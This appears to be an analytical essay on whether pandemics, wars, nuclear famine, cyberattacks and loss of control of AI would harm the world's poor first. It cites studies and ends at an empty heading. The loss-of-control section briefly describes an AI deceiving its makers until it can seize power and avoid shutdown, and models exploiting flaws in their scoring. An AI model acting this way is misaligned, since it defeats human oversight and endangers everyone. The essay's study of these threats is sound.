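On a simple count, COVID-19 looks like a counterexample. After the first outbreak in Wuhan, it spread early to some of the richest places on earth. In spring 2020, hospitals in Lombardy, Madrid and New York were overflowing while most of Africa had few recorded cases. Poor countries were often not hit first, because travellers carry a new virus along busy air routes, which mostly connect rich cities.

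The poorest countries do not seem to have lost the largest share of their populations either. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had 15 per cent of these deaths, roughly their share of the world's population. Low-income countries had 4 per cent, less than half their population share. Lower-middle-income countries, including India, had 53 per cent, well above their population share.

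Statisticians have to model many of these deaths because many poor countries do not register them fully. India's death toll has been especially disputed. Zimmermann, Mukherjee and Kim (2022) tried to allow for the deaths and infections missing from India's official counts in *Meta-analysis of nationwide SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates in India*. But the undercount would have to be very large to bring death rates in the poorest countries up to the world average.

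Age explains much of this pattern. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and poor countries have younger populations. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) calculated what share of infected people would die in each region if only age, sex and existing illnesses mattered. Their estimates were 0.11 per cent for western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07 per cent for the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific. They warned that the figures for poorer regions were lower bounds, because the calculation started from death rates in countries with advanced health systems.

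*Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) estimated how far the true rates exceeded the lower bound. Levin and colleagues gathered every antibody survey from a developing country that had tested a representative sample of people by February 2021. Antibodies remain after mild infections that no doctor records, so the surveys gave a fairer count of infections. The researchers then compared infections with deaths at each age and found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as an infected person of the same age in a rich one. Across all ages, though, about 0.5 per cent of infected people died in the typical developing country, much the same as in rich countries, because younger populations roughly offset worse care.

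An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a disease in a rich country kills 0.1 per cent of infected people under 60 and 3 per cent of those aged 60 or over, and both rates are twice as high in a poor country. People aged 60 or over make up 25 per cent of the rich country's population and 5 per cent of the poor country's. If 100,000 people catch the disease in each country, and their ages match those of the population, 825 die in the rich country and 490 in the poor one.

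| Country | Deaths under 60 | Deaths at 60 or over | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 75 | 750 | 825 |
| Poor | 190 | 300 | 490 |
| Poor, if its people were as old as the rich country's | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 |

The poor country has far fewer deaths, even though the disease is twice as dangerous there at every age. But nearly 40% of the people who die there are under 60, compared with about 9% in the rich country, so each death takes away more years of life on average.

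Defenders therefore have good evidence that poor people were more likely to die of COVID-19 than rich people of the same age, but not that the poorest countries lost a larger share of their people than rich countries did. Anyone counting lives lost should include the old people who died in Lombardy, even though adjusting for age reduces their effect on the comparison. Age-adjusted death rates measure vulnerability, which helps to predict what would happen in a pandemic that killed people of other ages.

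Youth did not protect people in the 1918 pandemic, when deaths were concentrated among young adults. NEJM Clinician reports that people under 45 would account for 86 per cent of the deaths that Murray and colleagues predicted. If a future disease killed people at those ages, poor countries would be at a disadvantage because they have younger populations as well as worse care.

Comparing people within one rich country avoids some of the trouble with missing records. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that, after adjusting for age, there were about 128 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in the most deprived areas of England between March and May 2020, and about 59 in the least deprived. Everyone could use the same free health service, so the cost of treatment can't explain much of the difference. More of it probably came from jobs that people could not do at home, crowded housing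 and poorer health beforehand.

Levin and colleagues attribute the higher burden in developing countries to limited health care and to the spread of the virus among older people, whom rich countries had shielded somewhat better. They call for vaccines and effective medicines to reach developing countries. Their surveys ended in February 2021, when very few people there had received a vaccine, so unequal access to vaccines cannot have caused the doubled death rates they found, but was an additional disadvantage. According to Our World in Data, which tracked vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

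### Would an engineered pathogen follow the same pattern?

Nobody can say where an engineered pandemic would begin. An attacker might choose a rich capital, and an accident would most likely happen near a laboratory. Air travel would then probably carry the disease to other rich cities early, as it did in 2020. Defenders should drop the claim that a pandemic would hit the poor *first*, because they have little evidence for it and their argument doesn't depend on it.

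The claim that the poor would be hit *hardest* is much safer, though not certain. Murray and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the burden would fall overwhelmingly on developing countries "irrespective of the lethality of the virus". If a disease killed nearly everyone who caught it, good hospitals would save few people, and wealth would help mainly by letting people avoid infection. Someone with savings and a job on a laptop could stay home for months, which a street trader could not do, but a farmer in a remote village might be safer than either. And if the disease mainly killed old people, the poorest countries could again lose a smaller share of their populations than rich ones.

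For diseases that good care can treat, there is no obvious reason why poverty would matter less if the pathogen were engineered. The head of Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, argues in Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that whether a pathogen is man-made may not matter for public health, because countries need to detect and respond to it either way. A new pathogen would also require a new vaccine, and countries that can pay in advance will probably get it first unless governments agree otherwise beforehand. Gavi now has a fund for rapid spending in an outbreak, which helped send mpox vaccines to Africa, but its head writes that there is still no predictable source of money on the scale an engineered pandemic would require.

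Donors are cutting the aid that pays for much of this work. Think Global Health reported in 2025 that WHO was $2.5 billion short and that the United States, which once provided a fifth of its money, had withdrawn its funding. The White House also proposed cutting $6.2 billion from the US aid agency's global health programmes, which would have reduced direct American health aid to other countries by 62 per cent. This was only a budget request, but Gavi's head was still describing a collapse in funding the following year.

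Think Global Health expects engineered diseases to do the most damage in fragile states, and cites Sudan as a warning. In 2023, armed forces there seized the national public health laboratory, which held live samples of cholera, polio and measles. Looters emptied clinics, and vaccination campaigns stopped. AI played no part in this, but a state in that condition could do little about a new disease, whoever had made it.

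This evidence strengthens the unequal-burden argument, but it also helps the critics. AI might make a pandemic more likely, but much of the inequality in who died would come from health care decisions that people are making now, which already affect who dies of measles. A critic can accept all of these death rates and still say that the injustice is happening now.

Few governments in the Global South have planned for the danger. NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of 141 Global South countries, found that only 27 per cent had a national AI strategy and that none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. This gap matters less than it may seem, because companies in a few rich countries and China build the most capable models, and a Zambian strategy, for example, would not stop anyone from misusing them. NTI therefore wants Global South governments to press for regulation where the models are made,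 as well as to improve their own defences.

It also calls for those rules to leave room for AI to improve health care, which could be difficult. When OpenAI released a model for biology and drug development in October 2026, it restricted access to organizations that could demonstrate a legitimate mission, proper governance and control over who used it, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Those conditions are sensible for a model that refuses fewer risky questions. But a small university laboratory in a poor country may find them harder to meet than a drug company. If that laboratory worked on a disease that drug companies neglect, restrictions that make everyone safer could hold back research that people with the disease need.

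## Who suffers in war, famine and attacks on essential services

Most armed conflicts of the past forty years took place in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. If AI makes war more common or more destructive, people in poor countries will probably suffer most of the harm. This version of the unequal-burden argument depends on where wars happen, while the argument about pandemics depends on how well rich and poor people survive the same event. Defenders still have to show that AI adds to the danger. Nuclear war and cyberattacks are harder cases for them, because a large enough nuclear war would cause famine in rich northern countries too, and the countries that rely most on computers have the most systems for hackers to damage.

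### Armed conflict

In 2020 Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a government, its highest number, according to the counts that Abungu and colleagues cite. In 2017 it also had more than 50 conflicts between non-government armed groups. Such wars can last for decades. In *The Unequal Burden of War* (2006), Plümper and Neumayer found seven countries at civil war throughout their study period, 1975 to 2002: Colombia, Chad, Ethiopia, Sudan, India, the Philippines and Indonesia. Counts of conflicts give Russia's invasion of Ukraine the same weight as a small insurgency, so a count of recent deaths would look less concentrated outside Europe.

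Abungu and colleagues expect AI to make wars easier to start. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so the public has less reason to object. AI could also let more people fight, because weapons that aim themselves require less training and a handful of people could direct many drones. Attacks could also become more frequent and severe. Machines can operate for longer than soldiers and work in smoke or poisonous air, and attackers who are far away and hard to trace face fewer restraints. If both sides automate their decisions, one error could set off a rapid exchange of attacks that harms many civilians before anyone intervenes.

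The point about soldiers' lives applies best to foreign governments that join another country's war. Abungu and colleagues mention accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other weapons to the factions in Sudan, and reports that China supplied them to the Congolese government. A foreign backer that sends only equipment risks none of its own people, and the Sudanese or Congolese who live under the drones cannot vote in the country that sent them.

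Recent wars are good evidence that new weapons reach poor countries quickly, but much weaker evidence about AI. Tombe and Kilungu report that Ethiopia used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone against rebels in Tigray, that Mali used it against separatists in 2024, and that both sides in Sudan are using drones against each other and against civilians. They class the TB2 as semi-autonomous, and a human operator decides when it fires. They also cite a United Nations panel's report that forces in Libya deployed a fully autonomous drone in 2020, though experts dispute whether it chose its own targets. We therefore can't infer from these cases how much deadlier such wars would become if machines made more of the decisions.

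Autonomous weapons might even kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, proposed a design meant to make these weapons behave more ethically than soldiers. The design might work for an army that wants to spare civilians and has lawyers and reporters watching it, but it would not protect civilians whom a commander is attacking on purpose, as in Sudan.

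Battlefield deaths are only part of the harm. Plümper and Neumayer cite an estimate that a civil war lowers average income by 2.2 per cent a year relative to what it would have been without the war, so a ten-year war would leave people about 20 per cent poorer. They also describe research on the lasting effects of the civil wars of 1991 to 1997. In 1999 alone, the countries where those wars took place lost about 12 million years of healthy life to the death and disability the wars had caused, and neighbouring countries lost perhaps another 3 million. The total was close to twice the World Health Organization's estimate of the direct harm from all the wars of 1999.

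AI could do more damage by making wars longer than by making battles bloodier. Drones that foreign backers can replace indefinitely might well prolong a war, because neither side would run out of the means to fight. But a better-armed government might defeat a rebellion sooner, and nobody yet has the evidence to say which would happen more often.

Defenders can fairly claim that most of the people these wars endanger are poor. Their claim that AI will make the wars worse is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Abungu and colleagues mostly describe many separate wars getting worse, so defenders who call this a catastrophe have to add those wars together or point to a single very large attack.

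### Nuclear war

Dubber and Lazar note that public statements by nuclear-armed states suggest they would all prefer to keep AI out of the decision to launch. AI could still contribute to a nuclear war less directly, for example if a warning system misread its data or leaders felt they had to decide faster than an enemy's software. These possibilities don't provide a basis for estimating how much AI raises the chance of such a war.

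Much better work exists on who would die in a nuclear war. The best-known estimate was published in *Nature Food* in 2022 by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues. The university's account, *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, describes their method. They first calculated how much soot would rise from burning cities and block sunlight. They fed the results into a climate model, then used a farmland model to estimate how much maize, rice, wheat and soybean each country could still grow. They also estimated the effects on pasture and fisheries, and then calculated how many calories each country would have per person.

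CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) describes a study of six hypothetical nuclear wars. Five were between India and Pakistan and produced 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot, and the sixth was between Russia and the United States with its NATO allies. The world would cool by 1 to 16 °C, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, and the effects could last a decade or more. The death estimates below, for the smallest and largest wars, come from CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*.

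| | Smallest war (India and Pakistan) | Largest war (United States, its allies and Russia) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | about 100 | 4,400 |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Fall in the world's calorie production | 7% | about 90% |
| People killed directly | 27 million | 360 million |
| People killed by famine | 255 million | more than 5 billion |

For every person the weapons killed directly, more than nine would starve after the smallest war and about 14 after the largest. Most of the direct deaths would be in the countries at war. Many of those countries are rich in the largest war, but in a war between India and Pakistan, even the direct deaths would be mainly in the Global South.

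After the smallest war, the Middle East and parts of Central America and Asia would run short of food, while most other countries could eat normally. The cold would damage harvests most at middle and high latitudes, which include big exporters such as Russia and the United States. If the exporters kept their food at home, countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imports would go hungry even though they had no part in the war. A bigger war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, according to figures from Xia's team cited in *Extinction of the human species*.

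In the largest war, however, nearly every country would starve, except for Australia, Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil, Paraguay, Oman and a few others. The United Kingdom's food supply would fall more sharply than India's, because India is closer to the equator and would cool less. Paraguay would avoid starvation despite being much poorer than the United Kingdom. Latitude and farmland would protect a country better than money could, so the poorest countries would not necessarily suffer most.

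Money would matter so little partly because Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop. If some trade continued, fewer people would probably die, but rich countries would outbid poor ones for the food on sale, so the famine might be less equal than the study suggests. The smallest war would cut production by 7 per cent, which would leave enough food for everybody if countries shared it. Its 255 million deaths would therefore come mainly from a failure to share food. Plümper and Neumayer cite the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen for the same point about ordinary famines, in which the poor starve because food doesn't reach them or they can't afford it.

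Xia's method also doesn't show who would starve within each country. The researchers assumed that the food would keep as many people as possible alive at a minimum ration and that everyone else would get nothing. So if a country of 10 million people had enough food for 7 million, they would count 3 million deaths. In practice, even in a rich country, the people who went without would very probably be those with no savings, land or influence over whoever controlled the food.

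Scientists disagree about how bad the famine would be. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's results with those of a team led by Jon Reisner, which predicted that cities would produce less soot and that it would spread less widely. With little soot in the upper atmosphere, there would be no great cooling, and most of the deaths could be in the countries that had fought. People in other countries could still go hungry, though. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that the countries under attack would lose much of their industry, which would reduce supplies of fertilizer and pesticides and cut harvests elsewhere.

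Other gaps probably make the estimates too low. Xia and her colleagues left out radioactive fallout and the extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, according to The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War*. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that the work was useful but relied on national crop figures, although crops vary by region within a country. Xia says the work relies on many simplifications.

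The unequal-burden argument is therefore strongest for a limited nuclear war, and even then it depends on the soot estimates being roughly right. For a war between the superpowers, its defenders would do better to say that nearly everyone, rich or poor, would starve.

### Attacks on essential services

Seth Lazar co-wrote a 2023 essay denying that avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority, but he and Timothy Dubber worry about software agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. These agents would not have to be smarter than people to be dangerous. Unlike an autonomous tank, which eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, they can copy themselves and keep going. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives a government power over its enemies. They think the agents would especially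 attract small states that can't afford nuclear weapons.

When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Existing AI tools could already help with most stages of a cyberattack, but agents were unreliable at deciding what to do in a messy real network. That weakness has been much less reassuring since the break-in at Hugging Face, although a software company is a very different target from a power station.

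It is less clear who would be hurt by cyberattacks. A clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to a hacker, and many health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. Rich countries have far more machines for an attacker to reach. Old equipment can also make recovery easier. When hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and working the switches by hand.

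Poorer countries are likely to be more vulnerable when an attack does reach them. They have fewer specialists to clean infected machines, less money to hire help from abroad and more outdated software. They may also have no alternative when a service fails. In Kenya most adults send and receive money by phone, so a long network failure would leave a market trader unable to pay her suppliers, while a richer person could use a bank card or a foreign account. Within almost any country, the rich can buy generators and bottled water while the poor wait for public power and water to return.

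Countries in the middle could be worst off, because they have put their services online but cannot yet defend them well. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers. A few weeks later, another attack forced the public health service to shut down its systems, and hospitals went back to paper. Costa Rica is richer than most of the Global South and has good public hospitals. A poorer country with equally digitized hospitals would have found it harder to recover from the same attack.

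AI can help defenders too, by finding flaws before attackers do. Once a company has fixed a flaw in a widely used program, a hospital in Malawi can install the same update as a hospital in Munich, if it has a legal copy and someone to install it. Software made for one local utility is harder to protect, because no big company has a reason to check it. If developers limit their best cyber models to organizations that can prove they are trustworthy, as OpenAI has done with its model for biology, a small water company in a poor country could be among the last to get access.

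Dubber and Lazar want governments to research defences against hostile agents and to keep manual backups for important services. The research is expensive, but a country that still has manual controls could keep them fairly cheaply. Aid donors who pay to computerize a clinic or a power grid could also pay to keep a way to run it manually.

The evidence for the unequal-burden argument is weakest for cyberattacks. There are records of deaths among rich and poor from influenza and famine, but no similar records for cyberattacks, and few deaths can be confidently blamed on one. Defenders of the argument can reasonably say that poor people would wait longer for their services to return, but not yet that more of them would die.

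### Women and men

A feminist critic would also ask which poor people die. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper have tested whether disasters and wars shorten women's lives more than men's. Their 2007 paper, *The Gendered Nature of Natural Disasters*, covers up to 141 countries from 1981 to 2002. They used the ratio of female to male life expectancy, which is 110 per cent if women live to 66 and men to 60. They compared changes in this ratio with the share of the population that natural disasters killed, and with a score for women's economic and social rights.

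Disasters shortened women's lives more than men's on average. The gap was larger in more severe disasters and smaller where women had higher status. Neumayer and Plümper conclude that men and women died in roughly equal numbers in countries where women's status was high, so the gap came mainly from how societies treated women and very little from physical differences between the sexes.

Their examples include the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which struck when many Indonesian fishermen were out at sea, where the waves were still low, while their wives were at home on the coast. In parts of Sri Lanka, it was mostly boys and men who had learned to swim and climb trees. During the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, a father who couldn't hold on to both his children let go of his daughter, because his son had to carry on the family line. Disasters can also kill more women than men in rich countries. The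 1995 Kobe earthquake killed 1.5 times as many women as men, partly because many elderly women lived alone in poor districts whose houses collapsed or burned.

The statistical result has limits. Three disasters, in Ethiopia, Sudan and Bangladesh, caused almost half of the deaths in the sample. Life expectancy also can't show whether more women died than men or whether the women who died were younger. However, more men than women die in thunderstorms and flash floods in the United States, and the same was reportedly true of the immediate deaths from Hurricane Mitch in Central America in 1998, probably because men spend more time outdoors and take more risks.

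Famine is the most important exception for anyone worried about nuclear war. In many severe famines, men died at higher rates than women, who need less food and have more body fat to live on. But in several Ethiopian and South Asian famines, more girls than boys died in infancy or early childhood, which Neumayer and Plümper attribute to families giving boys more of the food. So women in general would not necessarily starve first after a nuclear war, but there is good reason to fear for small girls where families favour sons.

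Plümper and Neumayer found that war shortens women's lives more than men's on average, even though most soldiers are men. They used data from 1975 to 2002, with 106 countries in their main analysis, and allowed for income, literacy, women's employment, natural disasters and HIV. A war between states lowered the ratio of female to male life expectancy by about 0.38 percentage points, and a civil war by about 0.35.

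These effects are small in any one year but build up while a war continues, because in the model about nine-tenths of any change in the ratio of women's to men's life expectancy carries over to the following year. If men's life expectancy stayed at 60, a fall of 0.35 points in the ratio would take about 11 weeks off women's. After ten years of civil war, the ratio would be about 2.3 points lower, which would take off roughly 16 months.

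Plümper and Neumayer attribute this to the effects of war away from the fighting. War destroys farms and clinics, drives people into crowded camps, and exposes women to sexual violence as order collapses. Civil wars without an ethnic cause did not change the ratio, while ethnic wars hurt women much more, especially in countries where the state had collapsed.

Mass killing can shorten men's lives more than women's. Life expectancy in Cambodia under Pol Pot was extremely low for everyone, but women's was almost 50 per cent higher than men's. The data for such years are unreliable, however. A household survey suggests that the Rwandan genocide killed more men than women, yet the life expectancy figures show women losing slightly more years. Plümper and Neumayer warn against using their results to neglect civilian men, whom armed groups singled out for massacre in Rwanda and Yugoslavia.

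If AI weapons did replace soldiers, fewer men would die in combat, at least on the side that had the machines, while the loss of clinics, food and safety would continue to kill women and children. Women would then make up a larger share of the dead, even if the total fell. If Abungu and colleagues are right that governments start wars more readily when their own soldiers are safe, the number of women who die could also rise.

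## Whether losing control of AI would hurt the poor first

People could lose control of AI in different ways, and only some would hurt the poor first. AI systems might seize power suddenly and kill everyone. People might lose their influence over decades, as AI took over the work that now makes them useful to governments and companies. Or a few people might keep control of AI and use it to rule everybody else. None of these has happened on a large scale, so defenders of the unequal-burden argument have to reason about who would have the least protection, and their case is weaker here than for pandemics or wars.

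### A sudden takeover

Researchers have mostly worried about an AI system that deceives its makers until it is strong enough to take power, then acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Abungu and colleagues explain that a system might do this because, whatever its goal, it is more likely to reach it if nobody can switch it off and it controls more resources. This explanation applies equally in every country, and if everyone died within days, it would hardly matter who died first.

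Nobody knows enough about such a system, which doesn't exist yet, to predict where it would act first. If it needed computers, it might start with data centres, most of which are in rich countries and China. But it might instead try to escape notice by starting where governments had the fewest specialists watching, probably in poorer countries.

Ireri and colleagues asked more narrowly whether AI could become misaligned in some distinctively African way. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure. The mathematics of this adjustment is the same everywhere, so, they wrote, a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its scoring will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African developers also use the same basic model designs as everyone else.

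African languages, values and living conditions differ from those that dominate the training data, so a model may behave well in tests and badly in an African clinic. Ireri and colleagues see this as one example of how models in general can fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. They conclude that using models in Africa is more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce new ones.

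Their conclusion is about which kinds of failure can occur, not how often each would occur in different places. A fault that shows up mainly in unfamiliar conditions could well harm Africans before it harmed the people whose data trained the model, but the harm might not stay in Africa. Ireri and colleagues imagine a model with biological skills whose safeguards fail in some languages. A country with little regulation and strained hospitals would struggle to cope with a resulting outbreak, but an attacker who discovered the gap could get the model's help from anywhere by using one of those languages, and could release a disease anywhere.

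### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a disaster in which no machine ever needs to attack. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and nothing works without their labour. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In their account, it could disappear in stages:

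1. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people at most tasks. Companies that adopt it beat those that don't, partly because they can copy software at once but need years to train a person.
2. People earn less and so have less to spend. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, which gives companies a strong reason to make what ordinary people want. That reason weakens as the money goes elsewhere.
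3. Governments live increasingly on taxes from AI profits, and use machines as soldiers, police and officials. They have less need of an educated and cooperative population.
4. Companies use their new wealth to win laws and public support for more automation. If the state gives everyone an income instead, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
5. People can no longer influence what happens to them, and may eventually be unable to get food or shelter.

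Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people might be richer than today but have little say in an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole looks wealthy. Wages could rise for some years before collapsing, so the early stages might look like success.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour, and that this incentive would weaken as AI replaced workers. The paper is about humanity as a whole and doesn't claim that the poor would suffer first, but its argument gives some reason to expect it. A Norwegian who lost her job would still have a vote, honest courts and probably some savings. A garment worker in a dictatorship has few of these, and her labour may be the only reason anyone powerful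 has to take account of her. If employers stopped needing it, she might have nothing left to bargain with.

Higher prices would also hurt the poor sooner. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a poor household spends $600 of its $1,000 income on food, while a rich one spends $5,000 of its $50,000. If food prices double, the rich household can still afford the same food for $10,000. The poor household would need $1,200, which is more than its whole income, so it would have to buy less food.

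The middle classes of rich democracies would probably lose more influence than the poor, because they have more to lose. Someone who has never had a free vote, for example, can't lose it. The poor would still run out of influence sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. The comparison is good, but it also helps the critics, because it uses what has already happened to particular peoples to illustrate what might one day happen to everyone.

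This account may underestimate resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in scenarios of this kind every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, which could change the course of events or even reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and replied that companies could use their growing wealth to weaken the opposition. Jedlička is probably right that many people would resist, but this wouldn't protect everyone equally. Workers can win concessions by striking while employers still need them, but not once their jobs have gone.

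Jedlička also points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If customers wrongly believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Poor countries could similarly suffer before AI could do their work. Investors who expected software to replace call centres within a few years would have little reason to build one in Kenya now.

### Who would lose their work first

Abungu and colleagues expect many Global South countries to lose on prices as well as jobs. If AI makes labour less valuable everywhere, these countries' exports will fall in price relative to their imports.

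Office workers in rich countries could lose their jobs before factory workers in poor ones. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that companies will first stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay off increasingly senior staff. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, also think routine office work could be automated early, because it is already standardized and done on computers. Many physical jobs would last until someone built cheap and reliable robots, so a farm labourer in Malawi could still be working long after a London office had stopped hiring graduates.

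This objection is weaker for routine computer work, much of which rich-country companies have already sent to the Global South. An IT support worker in India might lose her job as early as one in Britain, and would probably have less to live on afterwards.

Lechuga López and Lara argue that poor people could lose out even if nobody automated their work. Suppose lenders, insurers and big buyers let AI decide whom to deal with, and it relies on records it can check. A market trader who works in cash has few such records, so she doesn't get a loan. Without the loan she trades less and leaves even fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely. Lechuga López and Lara call people like her economically "invisible". Colonial powers exploited people because they needed their labour, but companies that relied on AI could do without them.

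They expect this to happen within countries rather than to whole countries. Wealthy people in Lagos or São Paulo would stay connected to the AI economy while their poorer neighbours dropped out of it. They also describe a hopeful future in which AI gives everyone cheap expert help and location stops mattering, though they think a harsher version of the present is more plausible. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but they haven't measured how many people AI has already excluded in this way. It also describes a gradual harm, which would fail Ireri and colleagues' test of suddenness. Anyone who uses it to argue that a *catastrophe* would hit the poor first therefore needs to explain how exclusion turns into disaster.

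A family that grows its own food and owes nothing to a bank may be among the last to notice a slow loss of human influence, but the protection of living where there is little AI can disappear quickly. Abungu and colleagues note that fewer than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had internet access in 2011. About 44 per cent had it by 2020, and in the meantime people had used online platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. Ireri and colleagues add that AI can harm people who are still offline. AI-written propaganda can reach them by radio, text message or word of mouth, and foreign organizations may use AI to make decisions about them without their ever knowing.

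### The comparison with oil states

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thinks it critically important that hypothetical scenarios don't distract people from realistic problems, but he considers it realistic that people could lose their economic usefulness. In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, he compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be less democratic than similar countries without them. A dictator who hires foreign contractors to pump oil can pay his security forces from the sales. He has little reason to educate or protect his people, because they contribute little to his income. Ng fears that AI could weaken the incentive to look after people in many more countries, particularly the less democratic ones.

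Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison, and Drago and Laine take their paper's title from it. AI could be worse than oil in one respect. Oil eventually runs out, so a sensible ruler tries to develop other industries and needs workers for them. A ruler who lived on profits from AI might never need to develop other industries.

But oil states treat their people in very different ways. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, is badly wrong about Oman, which it lists with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as a place where oil pays for the state and most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources.

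| | Young children's deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | The same, 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 94% |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 59% |

Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much wealth to share based on what threatens their power. Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state. Norway did even better because it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A state that doesn't need its people's work may still serve them if they can vote it out or overthrow it.

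This makes the comparison less alarming for democracies such as Norway, whose citizens could keep their votes. It is more alarming for other countries, because Oman's example is not reassuring if AI ends the threat of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do so by helping a government predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. Princeton University, in its summary of a study on resource extraction, recommends strengthening democratic safeguards and spending windfalls on schools, infrastructure and social services before the income declines. The same advice would suit a country that expects AI to replace its workers, provided it acts while they still have some power to demand these measures.

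A bigger problem with using the resource curse to show that the *poorest* countries would suffer first is that most profits from AI would probably go to the United States, China and a few other countries. A government can neglect its people only if it has another source of income, and Malawi's government would still need Malawians to pay taxes. If the comparison holds, American or Chinese citizens will be the first whose governments stop needing them. Malawians would instead face the danger that their work would lose its value abroad and their government would have too little money to help them, even if it wanted to.

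Countries with valuable minerals might be an exception. Lechuga López and Lara expect that, in the worst case, the rest of the world would still want little from much of the Global South except land and natural resources. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Mining companies there still need miners. If machines replaced them, neither the companies nor the government would have much reason to listen to people who already get little of the wealth.

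### Rule by a few people who control AI

A small group could also use AI to take power and keep it permanently. The AI would still obey its owners, but everyone else would have lost control. Today, such rulers face the risk that soldiers might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers may overthrow a government that harms their families too badly. Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken both checks.

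Besides weak courts and regulators, Abungu and colleagues point to missing or unenforced data protection laws in many Global South countries, and to campaign groups there that are often short of money or under the government's influence. A ruler could use AI to send opponents constant personal threats or discredit them with realistic fake videos. Abungu and colleagues cite reports of AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

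Weak institutions don't always help a dictator, though. Mass surveillance requires reliable electricity, working networks and officials who act on what they learn. A wealthy dictatorship has all of these, so it could probably achieve near-total control sooner than a poor one. Abungu and colleagues' examples of AI surveillance include China and Kazakhstan, which are not among the poorest countries, and the United States, which uses surveillance towers on its border with Mexico. The first people to live under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship may therefore be fairly well off. But rich people in such a country would find it easier to leave or buy the ruler's favour.

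The argument about manipulation has a similar weakness. Abungu and colleagues expect future AI systems to know a great deal about their users and to talk so naturally that people treat them as friends. Surveys find higher trust in AI in some Global South countries, but this is weak evidence about who would be deceived first. People have to use a system before it can gain their trust, and heavy users are more common in rich cities than in villages without a signal. Anyone trying to take over a government would also gain more from deceiving ministers than farmers.

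If one group took over the whole world, local institutions would matter much less. A Danish court could do no more than a Zambian one against rulers whom neither country could resist. The new rulers might still treat people unequally, but we can't predict whom they would favour from the strength of a country's courts. The unequal-burden argument is stronger in the ordinary case of a president who buys AI tools from abroad and uses them to stay in office for life.

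### Harms that make one another worse

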